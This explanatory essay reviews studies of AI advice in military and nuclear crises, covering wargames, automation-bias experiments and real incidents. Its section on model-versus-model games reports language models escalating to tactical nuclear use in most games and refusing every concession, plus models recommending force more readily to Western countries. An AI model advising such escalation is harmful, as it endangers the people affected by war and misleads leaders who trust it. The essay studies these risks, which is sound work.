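League and Dawson think that future decisions will probably come from teams of humans and AI, and they want games that study whether such teams adopt the AI's answers. Finding enough players is difficult. Reliably detecting a 30-point difference between AI and human advisers would take almost 90 teams, nearly twice as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Researchers could reduce that number somewhat by recording a decision before and after the advice in every round, as the aircraft experiments did.

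### Language models fight each other

Games without human players show what a model might recommend if a leader asked it for advice. The best-known results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

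On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options appeared as verbal descriptions without numbers or a ranking.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes on military forces, in 95% of games. Threats of strategic nuclear attacks, which target the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

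The 95% figure is the share of games in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon. An adviser works for one side, so the share of players that used one is more relevant. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne's percentages convert to the following numbers.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Made strategic threats or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
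|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| All players | 32 of 42 (76%) | 18 of 42 (43%) | 3 of 42 (7%) |

Some of this escalation was accidental. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and at least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents. The table counts both wars, so it may also include some accidental uses of tactical weapons.

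Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Payne notes that the deadline was part of the scenario, so other features of the crisis could have contributed. The contrast still matters for testing AI advisers, because a model that recommends restraint in an open-ended exercise may not do so when the user says that time is running out.

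The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Both sides lost forces in nuclear combat, but a player that always chose restraint would steadily lose ground to one that did not. Even if the models did not know this rule, they could see the result of each turn. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains human leaders, or may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. His design cannot separate these explanations from the simpler one, that the models escalated because it worked.

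Payne's results are consistent with earlier research by Rivera and colleagues, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises. In that research, AI agents controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral starting point and with peaceful options available.

### Training or objectives

Panda and Reddie think models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. On this view, a model would tend to recommend escalation regardless of who asked or how they phrased the question.

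League and Dawson propose another explanation, based on a game they describe in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine. Language models played two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only in a third version, after Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

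They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell from the results which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in more than one way. One difference was that Payne's models chose from a menu, while theirs could write any move. A menu full of nuclear options may make models more likely to use them.

If "a few" runs means three, the first two versions produced six games without a nuclear attack, which would be consistent with a true rate of nuclear use as high as about 40%, but not with 95%. Near-universal nuclear use is therefore probably not a fixed property of language models in a crisis. League and Dawson's evidence that the objective caused the change is much weaker.

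The objectives explanation has some independent support from a test in which Lamparth and colleagues ran their simulations with and without the president's three priorities. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 recommend firing at Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often, although one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not recommend firing more often, but they recommended some forms of holding fire less often. A goal such as protecting American lives may therefore lead models to recommend force.

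Researchers could settle much of this cheaply by independently varying the objective, the deadline and the options offered. *The Prompt War* (2025) describes a conjoint experiment of this kind, in which a language model decided on military interventions and answered each version of the scenario 100 times. League and Dawson point out that repetition alone would not be enough, because a model has the same bias in every run. The experiment would also have to compare several models and check them against some outside standard.

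### From a model's recommendation to a leader's decision

In CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen tested several language models in a way that more closely resembles asking for advice. They used 400 foreign policy scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some widely used models favoured escalation much more than others. All the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

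These results mean that the choice of model could affect the advice an official receives. An American and a Chinese official who asked the same model about the same crisis might also receive different advice, and each might think it neutral. The results don't necessarily mean that the advice to the Western countries was too aggressive, because they only compare models and countries with each other, and there is no agreed right answer.

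How much this matters depends on whether people follow the advice, which no game between models can show. Suppose that a recommendation to use force makes a leader 20 percentage points more likely to use it, and a recommendation of restraint makes the leader 20 points less likely. If the AI recommends force in a share *r* of crises, its average effect on the use of force is

20*r* − 20(1 − *r*) percentage points.

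When *r* is one half, the two effects cancel. When *r* is three-quarters, the AI raises the use of force by 10 points. Payne's games and the CSIS test provide information about *r*, but only for particular models and scenarios. Estimating the 20-point effect requires experiments with people, and the effect may differ between recommendations to strike and recommendations to hold back. Tao's experiment estimates it only for a recommendation to strike.

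The two parts of the calculation may also depend on each other. People might quickly learn to distrust an adviser that recommends nuclear strikes in most crises, and a more moderate one could have more influence because its advice seems reasonable. The leader's choice of question may matter too. A leader who asks how to make a rival withdraw has given the AI an objective, much as League and Dawson gave one to Red. If the AI then recommends force, the leader may take this as independent support for a course the question already favoured.

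## Whether the findings carry over to leaders in a real crisis

None of the people in these experiments was leading a country through a crisis. A president has more experience than most survey respondents, decides with advisers in the room, and may have only minutes to prevent or start a war. The AI would also differ. Officials may have used it for years and found it nearly always right, and it may be a language model that produces arguments for its answers instead of a program that labels an aircraft "friendly" or "enemy". Each of these differences could change how much people rely on AI advice, some by increasing reliance and others by reducing it.

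### Elites and the public

The main argument for using ordinary people to learn about leaders comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. In 2022 he collected experiments run on both the public and elites (current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers) and compared how much a change in the scenario changed each group's answers. The effects differed significantly between the two groups in 39 of 162 comparisons (24%), and in only 19 (12%) after he adjusted for the number of tests.

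Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, dropped 23 comparisons that did not test a real political treatment and pooled similar ones from the same study. This raised the share of significant differences to 21 of 90 (23%), and they judged that Kertzer's conclusion still held. But they found that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and 30 affected elites. Two groups that both ignore a change in the scenario will look alike, even if they would respond differently to a change they noticed. Elites and the public differed significantly in 43% of the comparisons where the treatment affected the public, and in 63% of those where it affected elites.

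These higher percentages probably exaggerate the gap. In a small elite sample, an effect often reaches significance only because chance has inflated it, so selecting significant effects also selects cases where chance made elites look less like the public. Public samples are a reasonable first guide to how elites respond, but nobody can yet predict the many exceptions.

Even if treatment effects were identical for leaders and the public, the two groups could still differ in how much they rely on AI overall. In the aircraft studies, labeling the adviser an AI instead of an analyst barely changed the behavior of either cadets or the public, so the two groups look alike by Kertzer's method. Yet the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kertzer's comparison of foreign policy opinions has the same limit. Elite and public answers correlated at 0.76 to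 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences, but the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every official were exactly 20 points less willing than the public to use force on every question.

Professionals have usually differed from the public in studies that compare how the two groups respond to AI. The cadets did, as did national security forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and British members of Parliament, who reacted differently from voters to an automated nuclear threat. The results for cadets and forecasters suggest that public samples overstate how readily leaders would defer to AI. However, the forecasters were working on their own subject. A president who has spent decades judging rivals' intentions may know no more than a survey respondent about whether a satellite has detected a missile launch, and would then have as much reason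 to defer.

The political scientist Peez included 253 US executive staffers in a paired experiment about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Researchers could test officials directly by adding AI advice to a similar study.

### Advisers around the table

If group discussion exposes mistakes, experiments on individuals exaggerate the danger of a bad AI recommendation. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested whether discussion corrects three biases that make people more hawkish: taking risks to avoid a loss, assuming that a rival's harmful act was deliberate, and rejecting a proposal because a rival made it. In three large experiments, groups were as biased as individuals. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as homogeneous ones. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne says groups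 may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction.

Those groups had no AI adviser, so the comparison is imperfect. Most members of a group share a bias such as taking risks to avoid losses, so nobody is in a good position to correct it. A wrong AI recommendation is often a factual error, which one well-informed member could expose. Whether that member's knowledge helps depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose each of five advisers independently has a 30% chance of noticing that a recommendation is wrong.

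| How the group decides | Chance of rejecting the wrong recommendation |
|---|---|
| One adviser decides alone | 30% |
| A majority of the five must object | 16% |
| Any single objection is enough | 83% |

The five advisers catch fewer mistakes under majority rule than one adviser would alone. Letting any adviser block a recommendation catches many more, but it also blocks sound recommendations. If each adviser wrongly objects to 10% of those, the group will block 41% of them. Advisers who look at the same screen are also unlikely to make independent errors. If they all notice a mistake or all miss it, the group has a 30% chance of catching it whatever the rule. This may partly explain why a second crew member did not reduce commission errors in Skitka's simulator.

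In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) think AI could either reduce groupthink or deepen it. They convened technology and regional experts to discuss a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Officials might discover options they had overlooked if they asked an AI to criticize their preferred plan, but they might converge on the AI's view if they thought it was all-knowing. One expert compared having the AI there to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

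When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts a hypothetical assistant that proposed military action, the experts asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. This is only weak evidence against deference, because technology experts are unusually likely to ask such questions and nobody had to act on the answers.

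Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that builds an AI adviser could gain influence over decisions, and that the Department of Defense has the money to build the best one. In a real meeting, an official who seems to defer to the AI may therefore be deferring to the department that owns it. None of the experiments on AI advice separates deference to the AI from deference to its owner.

### Thirty seconds to answer

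Many people expect leaders to rely on AI more when they are in a hurry. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people worked without a time limit. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time.

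That 80% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, and accuracy across all of those puzzles was 14.3 points lower than without it. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about

14.3 / 52.8 = 27%

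of them. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot got about 51% of puzzles right, so access to an assistant that was wrong half the time still improved their performance.

In the second experiment, 228 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had unlimited time.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | 53.9% | 49.9% |
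| Followed right advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but they did not consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong answers more often. This counts against the assumption that people defer to AI more when they are rushed.

This may be weak evidence, though, because Shaw and Nave scored puzzles as incorrect when people ran out of time. If they also counted those puzzles as cases of not following the AI, the time limit would have automatically lowered the rates of following both right and wrong advice. Suppose that running out of time explains the whole drop for right advice, from 80.3% to 67.4%. About 16% of the answers would then be missing. If the same share were missing when the advice was wrong, people who answered in time would have followed wrong advice about 86% of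 the time (72.3 / 0.84), well above the 74.6% without a limit. The rates for completed answers only would show whether this happened.

Solving a puzzle in thirty seconds is also very different from responding to a missile warning in ten minutes. Leaders might have time for a few questions but not for an independent analysis. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that AI could use up some of that time, because officials would have to authenticate its output and consider whether a rival had faked videos.

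### An answer instead of "I don't know"

When evidence is weak in a crisis, the best response is often to wait and find out more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026) found that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong.

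In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People also rarely declined when the advice appeared without their asking for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this could not have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model was likely to get wrong. Someone who expects a language model to answer questions about films correctly has a good reason to use its answer. The participants' mistake was to be so confident in the model when they could not judge its accuracy on these questions. Officials could easily make the same mistake with a system that performs well on routine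 questions and badly on an unprecedented one.

Higher stakes only partly reduced the problem. In the fourth of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

| Participants with money at stake | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
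|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | lost 3 cents |
| AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% | lost 36 cents |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The payments made people more careful with AI. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%.

Shaw and Nave found a larger improvement in their third experiment, which combined payments with immediate feedback on every answer. People rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, and followed right advice slightly more often. Leaders have much more at stake than these participants, but they rarely get such feedback. For example, a government that strikes first to prevent an attack may never learn whether the attack was coming.

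Losing "I don't know" as an answer matters for escalation because uncertainty often holds people back. The professionals Whyte studied hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was driving a crisis. A confident AI adviser might end that hesitation, which would be dangerous if the adviser wrongly reported an attack but useful if it correctly identified a false alarm. A confident human adviser might have the same effect, but neither the puzzle experiments nor the film experiments included one for comparison.

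### An adviser that can argue

Most of the military experiments used very simple advice, such as a one-line identification, a label on a video or a risk score. Officials now use language models that summarise evidence, answer questions and defend their conclusions. An official could ask such a model what evidence supports a warning and what would change its assessment, and might discover a mistake they would have missed with only a risk score. But a model can also produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which language models were highly persuasive even when they conveyed misinformation.

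Shaw and Nave's experiments are the closest to this situation because participants could question the chatbot as much as they liked. Most still accepted its wrong answers, even though they could have caught many of them with a little arithmetic. Being able to ask questions is not much of a safeguard if people don't use it to check the answer, and an official would find a claim about an adversary's intentions harder to check.

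The experiments cannot show whether conversation increased reliance, because no participants received the same wrong answers as a single line of text. Researchers could give officials the same wrong assessment as a risk score, a written argument or an open conversation, and record the officials' estimates before and after. They could also replace the puzzles with tasks closer to staff work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), for example, participants planned events and could use or ignore a generative AI's advice.

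Conversational AI may also make differences between people matter more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who expressed more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. In the aircraft task, where everyone received the advice whether they wanted it or not, Kahn and colleagues found no such link with trust. Attitudes toward AI can affect behavior more when people choose how much to consult it, so leaders may range from those who distrust AI and never ask for its view to enthusiasts who ask about everything.

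### Years of accurate advice

Participants usually used their AI adviser for a few minutes, and even the cadets in Tossell and colleagues' strategy course had theirs for three months. Officials could use the same system for years and find it consistently accurate. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera linked consistent accuracy to more automation bias errors.

One reason is that checking an accurate system takes effort and rarely finds anything. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm from acting on it and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

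*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If an AI system improves from one error in ten recommendations to one in 1,000, an error must do 100 times as much harm to justify the same check. An officer who stops checking a very accurate system may therefore be acting sensibly on most days.

A more accurate system can leave fewer uncaught mistakes overall, even if its users miss a larger share of the mistakes it makes. For example, if a system is wrong 100 times in 1,000 decisions and its users catch half of the mistakes, 50 remain. If a more accurate system is wrong ten times in 1,000 decisions and its users catch only one mistake, nine remain.

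An officer who has had years of good experience with an AI system is used to skipping checks on its recommendations. This peacetime habit becomes dangerous in a crisis, when an error does far more harm. Errors may also be more likely, because the adversary is behaving in new ways and may be trying to deceive the system. Checking is therefore more valuable, but the officer has less time for it.

Long experience with a system could also make officials more sceptical of it. Someone who uses it for years will probably see it fail, and in Tao's nuclear scenario a single earlier failure was apparently enough to remove the bias. The effect may depend largely on whether users learn of failures. They will hear about a false alarm that embarrasses a headquarters, but may never find out that an intelligence estimate was wrong if nobody acted on it.

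### What the Patriot and Vincennes crews did

Real accidents show how organisations and stress affect reliance on automated systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

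Through such training, the Army had in effect decided in advance how much its crews would rely on the system, so an operator who followed it was not making the same mistake as a student who forgets to look at a gauge. An experiment that tests individuals without orders or standard procedures would miss this influence, and teaching operators about automation bias would not remove it unless the procedures also changed. Procedures can constrain leaders in a similar way. If the rules for a missile warning allow ten minutes and require staff to present a list of strike options, those rules will affect the decision however well the president understands AI.

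The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. US Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. They concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

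The crew relied on Aegis too little, but this was probably not the kind of algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues studied, because there is no sign that the crew had lost confidence in the system. Under pressure, they seem to have misread or overlooked information that contradicted what they expected to see. Better evidence of the system's accuracy would not have helped much.

Stress alone does not predict whether people will rely on a system too much or too little, since the Patriot and Vincennes crews all thought they were under threat but made opposite errors. Their expectations may explain more, because the Patriot crews accepted a report that confirmed the danger and the Vincennes crew disregarded data that contradicted it. If this pattern holds generally, leaders who expect an attack will readily accept an AI warning and resist an AI report that nothing is wrong. AI advice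 would then make escalation more likely, even if the system's warnings and all-clear reports were equally accurate.

Three aircraft are far too few to establish a pattern. People also study these cases because they ended in deaths, while crews who correctly overruled a false alarm get little attention. Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation is further evidence against such a pattern, because participants were easier to talk out of a strike than into one. But those participants had no particular reason to expect an enemy. Researchers could test whether that expectation matters by telling half of the participants that an attack is likely before any advice arrives, and then varying whether the AI confirms or denies it.

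### Decision-support systems in the war against Iran

Commanders most recently used AI-enabled decision support in a major conflict during the 2026 war against Iran. Maven reportedly sped up the flow of information to senior commanders. If so, such systems now reach the senior officers whom experiments rarely recruit, and affect how quickly they can act.

The fact that commanders received information faster does not show how they treated it. They might have used the time saved to check recommendations more carefully, or they might have approved more of them. Even a complete record of approvals would not show how they treated the information, as the following invented example shows.

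| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations | 95 | 80 |
| Recommendations approved | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | at least 15 |

Suppose Commands A and B both approve 95% of the system's recommendations. Command A's trust could be perfectly calibrated, while Command B accepts at least three-quarters of the system's mistakes. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know which recommendations were correct, which is often hard to establish in a war. Damage and casualties provide some evidence about the strikes that went ahead, but usually not about the ones commanders rejected.

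A mistaken strike that follows an AI recommendation does not prove automation bias. The system may have repeated faulty intelligence that human analysts would also have believed, or the commander may have reached the same conclusion before seeing the recommendation. In an experiment, researchers can rule out these explanations by controlling the advice, but no army could randomly give its commanders wrong advice about real targets.

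Armed forces could approximate real conditions in exercises by having officers record their own judgment before the system displays a recommendation, inserting some errors without warning, and counting how many the officers catch. This would measure reliance among trained people who use the real software under their normal procedures. The results would still apply more to choosing targets than to deciding whether to start or widen a war, because commanders using Maven against Iran were already fighting one.
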